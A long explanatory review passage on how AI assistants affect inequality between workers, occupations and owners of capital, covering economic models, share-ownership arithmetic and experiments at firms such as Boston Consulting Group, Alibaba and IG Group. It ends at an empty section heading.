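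Because P and Q have opposite strengths, the tool's effect on the gap depends on which task it does. A tool for the second task would help Q first, and at quality 4 it would widen the gap in sums from 3 to 4. When one person is better at both tasks and the task qualities are multiplied, Benzell and Myers find that, whichever task the tool does, the gap narrows while the tool is better than only the weaker worker and widens once it is better than both.

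To find out which case is more common, they compared the mathematics and verbal scores of 1,618 Americans on the SAT, a college entrance test. The overall correlation was 0.61. It approached 0.8 among people in professional and administrative services, and was between about 0.3 and 0.5 in legal services and the information sector. They found no negative correlation in any industry or occupation. Earlier research on broader abilities is more mixed. Cognitive and social skills tend to be positively correlated, at 0.1 to 0.7, while social and manual skills are negatively correlated, at about −0.4 to −0.6.

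The positive correlations help explain why most experiments with early AI assistants found that they narrowed the gaps between workers. The tools did cognitive work better than the weakest workers but not the best. However, test scores are only a rough guide to skill at work, and the correlations within a single firm can be very different. If a firm hires people of similar overall ability, anyone who is better than a colleague at one task will tend to be worse at another. In the simplest version of Benzell and Myers' hiring model, the correlation within firms is always negative, whatever it is in the population. Everyone in such a firm also starts with equal output, so a tool for one task can only make their output less equal.

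An experiment on one generation of tools therefore can't by itself predict the effect of the next. A researcher who tested P and Q with tools of quality 2 and then 4 would see the gap shrink both times and might expect it to stay closed, but the next tool would reopen it with P in front. Measuring only the size of the gap could also mislead, because it is 1 at both quality 3 and quality 5, with a different worker ahead each time. A useful forecast would need to put each worker's skill at each task and the tool's quality on the same scale, and to allow for jobs changing. Lichtinger notes in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that experiments hold tasks fixed, so they reveal little about gaps between junior and senior staff who do different work.

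### Whether judgement stays scarce

All of this assumes that AI leaves people some judgement to exercise. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, object that the bicycle comparison fails once AI agents can plan, act and learn by themselves, because the agents then take over much of the judgement too. They expect AI to do any task whose results someone can measure, however prestigious, and they expect pay for such tasks to fall towards the cost of compute. Experts may speed this up, because the records they make of how they decide become training data.

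Catalini and colleagues still think that some human abilities will be scarce. As agents take on longer and riskier jobs, AI's capacity to act outgrows people's capacity to check what it did, so the rewards go to those who can verify results and accept liability for them. This answers the point about accuracy, since a system that rarely fails on short tasks may still make hard-to-find mistakes on long ones. But the argument is theoretical, and it holds only if checking stays much harder to automate than doing the work. Catalini and colleagues also warn that when AI checks AI, both may miss the same errors. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that such checks will never be good enough.

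Agrawal and colleagues are more confident that people will keep a role. They argue that a fully automated system has to work with judgement that somebody fixed in advance, and that small losses compound. If a person spots the next improvement 80% of the time and the system does so 72% of the time, or 10% less often, the system gets through about 2.6 improvements instead of 4. They conclude that better tools could make full automation less attractive, because they raise the value of human judgement. This conclusion assumes that the person's tool improves while the automated system stays the same. In practice, the same AI models can power both, and an agent that revises its plan partway through a task avoids some of the loss from fixing judgement in advance.

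Who gains may also depend on how much an AI system can do alone. In the model from *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), AI that can work only as a co-pilot tends to benefit the least knowledgeable people most, while autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable. But in the same model, the most knowledgeable people necessarily lose if AI matches them.

### A tool better than everyone at everything

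People who expect levelling can reply that the gap reopens only because the tool is incomplete. If P and Q had a tool of quality 5 or more for the first task and one of quality 4 or more for the second, they would produce exactly the same amount. Benzell and Myers likewise find that differences in skill no longer affect output once the technology is good enough at every task, and that balanced progress across tasks is the quickest way to reach that point. Until then, people remain unequal because they differ in skill at the tasks they still do without it.

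The reply is right about performance, but the situation it describes is the one Autor warned of, in which nobody's expertise earns a premium. Customers would have no reason to pay P or Q more than it costs to use the tools directly. Income would then depend on who owns the tools, the compute they run on, and other scarce things such as land, and on what governments redistribute. Some people could still earn money where customers want a human or where someone has to accept legal responsibility.

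*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models the approach to full automation. If AI can do a share *β* of all tasks, and a job consists of *τ* core tasks drawn independently, the chance that AI can do the whole job is *β^τ*. For a job with ten core tasks, that chance is about 35% when AI can do 90% of tasks, and about 90% when it can do 99%. Near full automation, total labour income and the number of human jobs shrink at the same rate, so the few people who still have jobs may be paid as well as before. But workers as a group have hardly any income to save, so they can't easily buy a share of the machines out of their wages.

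## The view that levelling moves income to the owners of models and compute

The third view accepts that AI makes people's work more equal, and holds that this helps concentrate income among owners. If a novice with AI can do an expert's job, the employer no longer has to pay for an expert, and the money the expert used to earn goes to the owners of whatever is still scarce. A tool that did every job better than people would leave most income to its owners, but on this view income starts moving to owners long before that. The argument could fail if workers become replaceable without losing pay, if they lose pay without owners gaining, or if ownership is broader than the view assumes.

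### Workers who are easier to replace

Employers pay a premium for strong workers if they can tell who is strong and if weaker workers can't do the job. Levelling undermines both conditions. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which people can get results through creative effort, at which able people have an advantage, or through mechanical effort, which AI makes more productive. While AI is weak, everyone still needs some creative effort, so results show who is able, but once AI is capable enough, everyone's results look the same.

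Chen and Meng expect employers to respond by relying more on credentials. A good report might come from a good analyst or from good use of AI, but a degree is still evidence about the person. More people would then get degrees, and job requirements would rise even though the work was no harder. If so, people with credentials would keep a premium that their output no longer justified, and some of the old inequality would survive levelling. Chen and Meng call this the weakest part of their argument because nobody has tested it for AI.

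Workers with equal skills can still earn high pay if demand for them is strong. Ten equally good surgeons can all earn a great deal if hospitals need twelve. Pay falls when the number of people who can do a job grows faster than the demand for it. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) therefore separate technologies that level expertise from those that create new tasks. They consider only the second kind unambiguously good for workers, because it creates demand for new expertise instead of "commodifying" what people already have. Autor is hopeful about mid-skilled workers, but he also worries that the price of expertise may fall.

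Experiments with AI assistants can't determine how much replaceability matters because, as Lichtinger points out, a trial that gives workers a tool and measures their output doesn't capture a firm's decision to leave a post empty.

### Easier entry and the price of expertise

*Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) models what happens to pay when AI makes an occupation both more productive and easier to enter. Higher productivity raises wages by increasing demand for the occupation's workers, while easier entry lowers wages by bringing in competitors.

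To measure entry barriers, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to rate the expertise needed for 19,265 tasks in 923 American occupations. The five levels range from tasks that people can learn in about a week to tasks that take about five years of training. They then asked it to rate the tasks again, assuming the worker has a capable AI assistant. The share of tasks at the second-highest level fell from 30% to 8%. They also removed the 21% of tasks where AI could do at least four-fifths of the work. With the lower requirements, an extra 11% of the workforce would qualify for the average occupation. For productivity, they used an index from a 2024 paper, which implies that AI saves 17% of working time in the average occupation. They chose that estimate to be conservative.

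The number of new competitors depends on which tasks AI takes over. AI could automate about 30% of the tasks of both university teaching assistants and aerospace engineers. For teaching assistants, these include some of the harder parts of the job, such as grading and preparing course material. Close to another 30% of the workforce could then do the remaining tasks. For aerospace engineers, the automated tasks are mostly documentation and record keeping. Few people are close to being able to do the hard engineering that remains, so the pool of qualified people barely changes.

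For small changes, Hosseini and Lichtinger derive an approximate rule for an occupation's wage:

change in wage ≈ ((*σ* − 1) × productivity gain − inflow) / (*σ* + *ε*)

Here the inflow is the number of newly qualified people who would take the job at its current wage, as a share of those already in it. *σ* measures how readily buyers switch to an occupation's output when it becomes cheaper, and *ε* measures how strongly higher wages attract workers. Suppose AI saves 17% of the time in an occupation, the inflow is 30%, and *ε* is 1. If *σ* is 5, the value Hosseini and Lichtinger use, wages rise by about 6% because buyers buy much more when prices fall. If *σ* is 2, wages fall by about 4%.

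Their full calculation lets workers move between occupations. The table shows the resulting 90–10 ratio of occupational wages.

| Scenario | 90–10 ratio |
|---|---|
| Before AI | 3.17 |
| Easier entry only | 2.90 |
| Higher productivity only | 3.88 |
| Both | 3.46 |

The productivity effect outweighs the effect of easier entry, so wage gaps between occupations widen. Easier entry lowers wages most in middle and upper-middle occupations. It has little effect on the best-paid occupations, because few people can meet their requirements even with AI, and these occupations also gain most from higher productivity. Althoff and Reichardt found overall levelling partly because the productivity gains in their study were roughly even across the wage scale. Both results depend on language models' ratings of how AI will change tasks, which nobody can yet check directly. The choice of *σ* also matters.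 Estimates of the related elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers usually lie between 1.4 and 2, well below 5.

A second version of the model includes only easier entry and accounts for the time people need to retrain. In this version, AI cuts the average retraining time between occupations from 1.15 years to 0.89. In the long run, the number of lawyers and related workers more than doubles and their pay falls by about a sixth. Pay in warehouse, shop and food-service jobs rises slightly because people leave those jobs. The variance of log wages across occupations falls by about 9%, and 80% of that fall happens within nine years.

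Some evidence from outside the model links expertise to pay. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a study of job advertisements in 39 countries by Klein Teeselink and Carey, who found that advertised wages rose after ChatGPT's release where automation raised the expertise a job required, but not where automation lowered it. Levelling can therefore hold down the price of a skill, though not everywhere, and the best-paid experts may not be affected.

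### Who keeps the saving

In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, labour is the only input and markets are perfectly competitive, so lower pay for lawyers makes legal advice cheaper and doesn't raise any owner's income. For levelling to move income to the owners of models and compute, those owners must be able to keep the saving.

Suppose a law firm pays someone $50 to draft a contract, and AI can do it for $5 worth of computing. A sole AI provider could charge $49 and keep $44. If several providers compete, the price falls to about $5 and the law firm keeps $45. If law firms compete as well, the client gets the $45. In general, the saving goes to the first seller who faces little competition.

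Competition is a strong objection to this view, because levelling can then destroy the expert's premium without making any owner richer. The strength of the objection depends on how closely firms compete at each layer of the supply chain. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a monopoly AI producer, and describes earlier work by Athey and Scott Morton in which a powerful provider's pricing affects how much firms use AI, what displaced workers earn and how well off people are overall. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) suggest in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that AI companies are charging little for now to grow quickly, so today's prices may not be a good guide to later ones.

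Low prices also help people only as customers. The person who used to draft the contract has lost $50 of work and saves $45 only when buying a contract. If AI made most of what that person buys cheaper, the savings could outweigh a lower wage, but savings on legal advice alone would not.

A related objection is that many AI tools are free, and income statistics leave out their value to users. Someone who gets free tutoring or a free explanation of a medical letter is better off with no change in income. If a free tool is worth $1,000 a year to everyone, counting it would reduce the ratio between incomes of $200,000 and $20,000 from 10 to about 9.6. In this example, income figures would overstate the gap in living standards only slightly. The correction would be much larger only if the tools were worth a large part of a low income. Users also can't save the benefit, pay rent with it or keep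 it if the provider starts to charge.

### What stays scarce

Chen and Meng argue that when AI makes skill less valuable, value moves to assets that AI can't reproduce, such as proprietary data, compute, distribution networks and the routines of a well-run organisation. Many of these assets belong to firms that use AI, so the gains need not go to AI developers. A supermarket chain with millions of loyal customers may profit more from a cheap model than the model's developer.

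Growiec and colleagues specify more exactly when owners of a scarce input gain income. In their framework, production requires both thinking, supplied by people and AI, and physical equipment, including compute and robots. When neither of two inputs can easily replace the other, the slower-growing one earns a rising share of income. Similarly, drivers in a town with many cars and few parking spaces spend more and more on parking.

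If AI always needs a person to use it, human work is the scarce part of thinking, so AI's share of income tends to zero and people and equipment divide the rest. If AI can do every essential task alone, thinking becomes plentiful and equipment becomes scarce, so equipment's share of income rises towards 100%. The owners of models do badly in the long run in both cases, because software is easy to copy onto any available hardware. The framework doesn't specify how much market power firms have, so a developer with no close rival could still do well. Even so, the third view is more convincing about the owners of compute than about the owners of models.

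*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* explains why the people who produce data may earn little from it. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Writers and researchers have been able to earn a living partly because copyright limits copying and partly because it was hard to extract useful insights from large amounts of text. AI makes this extraction much easier for everyone, so capital becomes the main advantage.

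One human skill, the ability to build AI, has stayed scarce. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) found that leading firms are taking a growing share of the AI specialists who change jobs. These specialists can demand a share of the gains, but they are few and work at firms that already lead.

Ownership of capital is far more unequal than pay. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The Stone Center (2025), a research centre on inequality, reports that it is typically 0.55 to 0.6 for wages in rich countries, counting people with no wages. For the United States, Growiec and colleagues give 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares, and report that ownership of technology start-ups is even more concentrated.

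Unequal ownership of capital has little effect on incomes if capital earns only a small share of total income. In their 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel note that capital's share of national income in rich countries has historically been 20% to 40%. Suppose the richest 1% receive half of all capital income and a tenth of all wages. If capital's share is 30%, they get 22% of national income. If it rises to 60%, they get 34%, even though they own the same fraction of capital as before.

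Trammell and Patel expect labour's share of income eventually to reach zero. The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that they treat several separate questions as one, including how easily machines can replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. The rate of wear matters a great deal for chips, since owners who must keep replacing them have less left to spend or reinvest.

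Workers' pay can also rise while their share of income falls. If total income grows from 100 to 200 and workers' share drops from 70% to 50%, their pay rises from 70 to 100. Autor and Kausik (2026), cited by Hosseini and Lichtinger, estimate that further automation would raise wages in all 12 industrialised countries they examined. Workers can therefore become better off while the gap between them and owners widens.

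### Chen and Meng's two regimes

Chen and Meng model how levelling and concentration together affect wage inequality. AI narrows wage gaps inside each firm by making its workers' output more similar. It can also widen gaps between firms, because those with more data, compute and know-how make more profit and share some of it with their staff. Inequality falls in the regime where the first effect is larger and rises in the regime where the second is.

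AI raises wage inequality if

*ξ*² × Var(log *K*) × (*e*₁² − *e*₀²) > *c*² × *S* × (1 − 1/(1 + *r*)²)

The left side is the increase in wage differences between firms, and the right side is the decrease within them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Chen and Meng's value |
|---|---|---|
| *ξ* | Profit-sharing: how much higher wages are, in per cent, at a firm with 1% more profit | 0.20 |
| *K* | A firm's data, compute and organisational know-how; Var(log *K*) measures how unequal firms are in these | Gini of 0.91 |
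| *e*₀, *e*₁ | How much more profit, in per cent, 1% more of these assets brings, before and after AI | 0.32 and 0.72 |
| *c* | Spread of ability within an occupation, relative to its average | 0.35 |
| *S* | Share of tasks that AI can help with | 0.50 |
| *r* | AI's contribution to output, relative to what an average worker's own skill produces | 0.53 |

With these values, a firm with twice another's assets makes about 24% more profit before AI and 64% more after it. The left side of the condition exceeds the right side, which is about 0.035, if a firm one standard deviation above the typical firm has more than about 4.3 times the typical firm's assets. If profit-sharing were half as strong, at 0.10, the firm would need more than about 18 times the typical firm's assets.

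Whether *e*₁ is larger than *e*₀ depends on whether AI is proprietary or a commodity. Chen and Meng call AI proprietary when producing with it takes more capital than ordinary production, so that firms rich in assets gain most. They call it a commodity when it takes less, for example because anyone can use a good open-weight model cheaply. With commodity AI, *e*₁ is smaller than *e*₀, the left side is negative, and wage inequality falls however much profit firms share. By Chen and Meng's condition, more concentrated assets push AI towards raising inequality only when AI is proprietary. When *e*₁ is smaller than *e*₀, more concentration makes inequality fall further. Chen and Meng also state that more concentration always pushes AI towards raising inequality, which contradicts their condition.

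With proprietary AI and the other values unchanged, the result depends on profit-sharing (*ξ*). The wage Gini falls by 0.014 if firms share nothing, hardly changes when *ξ* is about 0.17, and rises by 0.015 when *ξ* is 0.25. Estimates of *ξ* range from 0.07 to 0.25, so the Gini could fall or rise. The predictions also differ by industry, with the Gini rising by 0.022 in technology and AI platforms and falling by 0.026 in education and government under the values assumed for each.

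Sharing more profit with workers raises inequality in the model because it measures only wages. Suppose two firms each have ten workers earning 50, and AI brings one firm a profit of 1,000 and the other 100. If the owners keep all the profit, all 20 workers still earn 50 and wage inequality is zero. If both firms share a tenth of the profit, wages become 60 and 51, so wage inequality rises even though the owners have less. A country where owners kept all the gains from AI would count as levelling in this model, so its Gini can't be used to test the claim that income moves from workers to owners.

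Chen and Meng say their numbers don't settle the matter either, because the model identifies "the mechanism, not the verdict". Their baseline result, a rise of 0.005 in the wage Gini, is one of the six targets to which they fitted the model. When they refit the model without that target, the Gini falls by 0.009. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.015 to a rise of 0.026.

They also checked *e*₁ in two other ways. The extra revenue of firms that adopted AI implies a value of about 0.4, and rising market concentration in industries that use AI heavily implies about 0.7. Inequality starts to rise at about 0.64, so only the second value implies rising inequality. Wage data for 635 American occupations from 2019 to 2023 didn't help, because they end only months after ChatGPT's release and show which occupations AI might affect rather than which ones used it.

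The model doesn't predict runaway concentration at present, because the spread of assets would keep growing by itself only if *e*₁ exceeded 1. Chen and Meng think this could happen within 10 to 20 years if AI makes assets even more productive. They say it could also happen if labour became less important in production, but in their formula that change lowers *e*₁.

### Wages, wealth and small shareholders

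*AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, includes the income from capital that Chen and Meng leave out. It uses British survey data from 2016 to 2020 on the jobs, pay and wealth of 28,588 workers. About 60% of workers at the 90th percentile of income are in occupations where AI could do a large share of the tasks, compared with 15% at the 10th percentile. High earners therefore have the most pay to lose. They also have the most wealth, and they keep more of it in high-return assets such as company shares.

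In the paper's main scenario, AI displaces high-paid work, and wage inequality, as measured by the Gini coefficient, falls by 1.73 percentage points. But firms also need more capital, and because its supply can't grow fast enough to keep returns down, the wealth Gini rises by 7.18 points. Investments compensate many of the people whose pay suffers.

This is the clearest quantitative support for the third view, but Rockall and colleagues assume the size of the shock by having AI affect the same share of working hours as earlier automation did. The gains also go to owners of capital in general, who include more than the companies that own models and compute. If AI makes high earners more productive and also displaces some of their work, wage inequality falls by less or not at all, while wealth inequality still rises markedly.

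Many workers also gain because they own part of these companies through pension funds or small holdings of shares, which leads some people to doubt that AI concentrates income. But these gains are proportional to what people already own. Suppose AI doubles share prices. A worker with $20,000 of shares in a pension gains $20,000, which could provide about $800 a year. If AI also cuts that worker's $35,000 wage by 5%, the worker loses $1,750 a year. The worker would need about $44,000 of shares to break even, while someone with $2 million of shares would gain about $80,000 a year. Workers with fixed pensions may gain nothing, because their payments don't rise with the market.

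Shareholding could still spread the gains if ordinary savers owned much more of the market, which is the aim of proposals to give every citizen some capital. Growiec and colleagues consider these proposals, along with a basic income funded by taxing capital, the kind of policy most likely to reduce inequality once AI can do all essential work. At present, share ownership has a Gini coefficient above 0.9, so most of the gain from any rise in share prices goes to a small minority.

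Small savers have also been late to invest in AI companies. The blogger betterthanrandom notes in *Let them eat Nvidia chips* that many AI investments are private and closed to ordinary people. That is changing as companies such as Anthropic prepare to sell shares to the public, but new shareholders will pay a price that reflects the companies' growth so far. They will also get little control at Anthropic, where the co-founders' special share outvotes all others on general matters.

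## Who gains most when everyone gets the same AI assistant

All three views include claims about who benefits when people of different ability use the same AI tool. Researchers can test these claims by giving the tool to randomly chosen people and comparing the gap between weaker and stronger people with and without it. Most experiments so far have used chat-style assistants. Researchers often report the results in standard deviations, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average. On a bell curve, someone half a standard deviation above average does better than about 69% of people.

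### The first experiments

Three early studies led people to expect that AI assistance would narrow gaps in performance. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarises their findings. In one of them, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave writing tasks to 444 college-educated professionals and let some of them use the original ChatGPT. Access to ChatGPT raised writing quality by about 0.45 standard deviations and cut the time taken by about 0.83 standard deviations. The people who did worst without help gained most.

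Also in 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, using GPT-4. On tasks the model was good at, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that was over 40% higher in quality. The weaker half improved by about 43% and the stronger half by 17%, so the ratio of the stronger half's performance to the weaker half's fell by almost a fifth. On tasks beyond the model's abilities, AI could make consultants do worse. According to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from Harvard Business School's AI Institute, the study first appeared in September 2023, when almost no rigorous field evidence existed. A journal published it only in March 2026, so a recently published study may have tested older tools.

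In the third study, which Etzioni cites, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond examined the effect of a GPT-3-generation tool on 5,172 customer-support agents. With the tool, novices and less skilled agents resolved 30% to 34% more problems an hour, about twice the average gain of 15%.

All three studies compared people who already did similar work. A consultancy turns away most weak applicants, so its best and worst consultants differ much less than people in general do. *No Great Equalizer* (Haslberger et al., 2025) tested a representative sample of working-age people in Britain. But on its tasks, people with more education did no better than others even without AI, so there was no education gap for AI to close.

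### An education gap in Argentina

Cruces and colleagues designed a task on which education did matter and recruited participants from beyond a single firm. Between September and November 2025, 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 completed the task on their own computers. The 520 people in the lower-education group had finished secondary school but less than half of any further course. The 654 in the higher-education group had completed more than half of such a course, and most had finished it.

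Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food-delivery service or a home-appliance shop. They had to read a report with text, a figure and a table, then answer three questions about what had gone wrong and propose a solution. The report contained everything they needed. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also had a chat window with an assistant built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The assistant already had the report, and participants got a short tutorial on using the assistant.

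Another model, GPT-5-mini, marked every answer ten times, with content worth two-thirds of the score and writing one-third. Two economics students marked a tenth of the answers without knowing who had used AI, and their marks correlated above 0.9 with the model's. In the table, zero is the average score of lower-education participants without AI, and the unit is one standard deviation of that group's scores.

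| | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower education | 0 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Higher education | 0.55 | 1.38 | 0.83 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 | |

AI reduced the performance gap between higher- and lower-education participants by about three-quarters, from 0.548 to 0.139 standard deviations. Lower-education participants with AI also did far better than higher-education participants without it. Better prose was only part of the reason, since participants with AI were also more likely to find the root cause of the problem. The share who found it was 84% with AI and 50% without it in the lower-education group, and 88% and 65% in the higher-education group.

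The absolute gap shrank here, which can't happen in Chen and Meng's additive model, where AI contributes the same amount to everyone. The result fits better with Althoff and Reichardt's idea that AI reduces the skill a task requires, which is how Cruces and colleagues interpret it.

The remaining gap is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.31, so the true gap could be zero or more than half of what it was without AI. The marking scale may also understate the gap slightly, because 21% of higher-education participants with AI scored at or near the maximum, compared with 13% of the others. AI didn't make speed more equal. It saved the lower-education group about a minute and the higher-education group about a minute and a half, though that difference could be due to chance.

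### What the chat logs explain

Cruces and colleagues had a language model classify the conversations of the 471 participants who used the assistant. The two groups used it about equally, with participants in both averaging nearly three messages and asking for help with about 61% of the task's parts. Around two-thirds of users asked the assistant to draft the answer, and 64% pasted its text in full.

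The gap narrowed so much because many people in both groups handed in an answer that GPT-4.1 had largely written, so their own ability had little effect on it. Among participants who asked for a lot of help, those who spent little time on the task scored as well as those who spent longer. Time and effort mattered more in a follow-up without the assistant, where a sizable education gap reappeared.

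It is less clear from the logs why some of the gap remained. Higher-education participants gave the assistant more detailed instructions on how to think about the problem. They were also more likely to break the work into deliberate stages (22% against 14%) and to begin with a highly specific request (36% against 29%). If these last two habits caused higher scores, they would account for about 0.06 standard deviations, a little under half of the remaining gap.

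Copying probably doesn't explain why higher-education users had an edge. Lower-education users pasted the assistant's text in full more often (70% of the time, against 60%), and Cruces and colleagues suggest that combining AI text with their own writing may have helped higher-education users. But in their data, people who pasted everything scored highest on average, ahead of those who pasted part of it and well ahead of those who paraphrased. By those averages, the difference in copying would have put lower-education users slightly ahead.

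A simpler cause may be that fewer lower-education participants opened the chat. In the AI group, 81% of them did, compared with 86% of higher-education participants. If another 5% of lower-education participants had used the assistant and gained as much as the others, their group's average would have risen by roughly 0.09 standard deviations, closing more than half of the remaining gap. These are rough estimates from correlations, because the researchers randomised access to the assistant but not how people used it.

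### Customer service at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on people doing their normal jobs, whereas the Argentine participants knew they were in a study and did one task. For four weeks in January and February 2024, Alibaba gave an assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 customer-service agents on Taobao, its main shopping platform. All of them had been in the job for less than a year. The assistant used Alibaba's Qwen models to suggest, at the start of each chat, what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents could send the suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

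On average, agents with the tool identified problems 8.2% faster, and their customer ratings rose by 0.042 on a five-point scale. Customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues point out that the tool gave agents no new powers, so agents who couldn't approve refunds before still couldn't.

They then divided agents into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the experiment. The table shows the effect of access to the tool.

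| Earlier ratings | Time to identify the problem | Length of whole chat | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6.6% | −5.9% | +0.812 |
| Second | −11.0% | No clear change | +0.185 |
| Third | −11.5% | −2.3% | +0.076 |
| Fourth | −7.4% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Highest fifth | −4.0% | No clear change | −0.283 |

Weaker agents chose to use the tool more: the lowest fifth used its suggestions in 39.3% of their chats and the highest fifth in 18.3%. Agents who were newer to the job or usually took longer over a chat also used it more. About 18% of those with access never used it. Differences in use account for nearly all of the gap between the top and bottom of the table in time saved identifying the problem. For agents who used the tool in every chat, Ni and colleagues estimate that it cut this time by 16.8% in the lowest fifth and 18.3% in the highest. So some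 levelling came from agents deciding whether they needed help.

The large narrowing of the gap in ratings, including a decline among the best agents, probably overstates the effect of AI. Some agents in the lowest fifth had just had a bad month and their ratings would have recovered without AI, while some in the highest fifth had been lucky and theirs would have fallen. Comparing each fifth with agents in the same fifth who lacked the tool would remove this effect, known as regression to the mean. But Ni and colleagues' main equation has a single time trend for all agents, and if the estimates for each fifth use it too, they mix regression to the mean with the effect of AI.

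There are two signs that this happened. First, the estimates imply that using the tool in every chat would raise the lowest fifth's ratings by 2.1 points on a five-point scale, which is hard to believe when the tool helps only with the opening messages. Second, if we count the effect on the fourth group as zero, the five groups' effects average about 0.16, nearly four times the effect for agents as a whole. The speed results are more trustworthy, because the researchers didn't sort agents by speed.

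Other evidence also suggests that the tool hindered the best agents. Agents handle between two and three chats at once. When the top fifth used the tool, they spent about 24% longer in other chats before returning to a customer, and replied 8.6% more slowly. More of their customers came back within ten minutes. Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool disrupted a routine that worked well. They looked for signs that these agents got harder cases, trusted the tool too much or spent longer checking its suggestions, and found none. But they call their explanation suggestive, since nobody randomised how agents switched between chats.

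### Advice that someone has to act on

An Alibaba agent could send the assistant's suggestion to a customer unchanged, but a small business owner who asks AI how to earn more has to decide what to do with the advice. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested AI advice with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya, whose businesses included poultry farms, food stalls and cybercafes. The median participant was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year.

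In the second half of 2023, half of them received a GPT-4 assistant through WhatsApp that answered each question with three to five suggestions. The others received a standard business guide. The researchers then surveyed both groups four times about revenue and profit.

On average the assistant made no detectable difference. But the researchers had planned in advance to compare owners whose businesses had been doing better or worse than the median. Revenue and profit fell by nearly 10% among the weaker half because of the assistant, and rose by about 15% among the stronger half. Together, these effects would raise the ratio between a strong business and a weak one by more than a quarter. The loss is better established than the gain. In Otis and colleagues' online appendix, after a correction for testing several results at once, the loss has a p-value of 0.02 and the gain one of 0.09. (A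 p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.)

The paper's explanation changed between versions. In the 2024 draft, weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the difference seems to come from which advice owners chose to follow, rather than from what they asked or what advice they got. The HBS AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most* reports that weaker owners tended to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or buying advertising. Stronger owners more often made changes that suited their business. One arranged backup power for blackouts, and another added gaming accessories to a cybercafe.

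The same advice can help one business owner and hurt another. Suppose half of the assistant's suggestions would raise profit by 10% and the other half would lower it by 10%. An owner who picks a good suggestion 80% of the time gains 6% on average, while one who does so 30% of the time loses 4%. An owner can do worse than chance if the bad suggestions sound more sensible than the good ones.

Some weaker owners may have recognised the better advice but been unable to afford it, so poor judgement isn't the only possible explanation. Backup power costs money up front, while cutting a price doesn't. Before the experiment, monthly profits ranged from about $15 near the bottom of the sample to about $340 near the top.

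The university debating study, which Agrawal and colleagues used as evidence about judgement, also found larger gains for stronger participants. Cruces and colleagues cite it as a sign that people differ in how much they can benefit from AI. Debaters have to choose which arguments to make, deliver them and answer an opponent themselves, and ChatGPT could help much more with preparing the arguments than with the rest.

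### Outlines and finished articles

In a 2024 experiment at IG Group, a British financial trading company, the gap closed on one task and persisted on another, although the people and the company's own AI tools were the same for both. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, asked 78 employees to plan an article for the company's website and then write it. The participants were 12 web analysts, who wrote such articles regularly, 26 marketing specialists and 40 technologists, such as software developers and data scientists (Rand, 2026, *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*).

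Scores ran from 1 to 5. The table combines Rand's figures with those in Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026).

| | Plan without AI | Plan with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technologists | 3.02 | 4.05 | About 3.4 |

AI brought everyone's plans to about the same standard. It also raised the marketing specialists' articles to the web analysts' standard, but the technologists' articles were no better with AI than without it. (Their scores were 3.38 and 3.42, but the two accounts differ on which was with AI.) Vendraminelli and colleagues call the point where AI stops closing the gap the "GenAI wall".

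Even so, participants took an average of 22 minutes to write the article with AI, compared with 87 without it. If technologists saved nearly as much time, they could write several articles in the time one used to take. Their articles fell short in quality, but a company that cared mainly about volume might not notice.

The experiment included only 12 web analysts, some with AI and some without, so it can't distinguish a small remaining gap from none. It is also unclear why the technologists' articles were poor. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) reports that they made the AI's draft worse by cutting what they took for marketing spin, making articles too short for search engines to rank well, and deleting lines that invited the reader to act. The Harvard Business Review article, however, reports that many of them just pasted in the AI's text.

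Both accounts come from interviews, and both may be true of different people. If the technologists' edits made the draft worse, the technologists would have done better to leave it alone. If pasted text scored about 3.4, the tool's writing was mediocre and the marketing specialists knew how to improve it. The researchers could have tested this by having the same executives score some unedited drafts.

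### Skill in using the assistant

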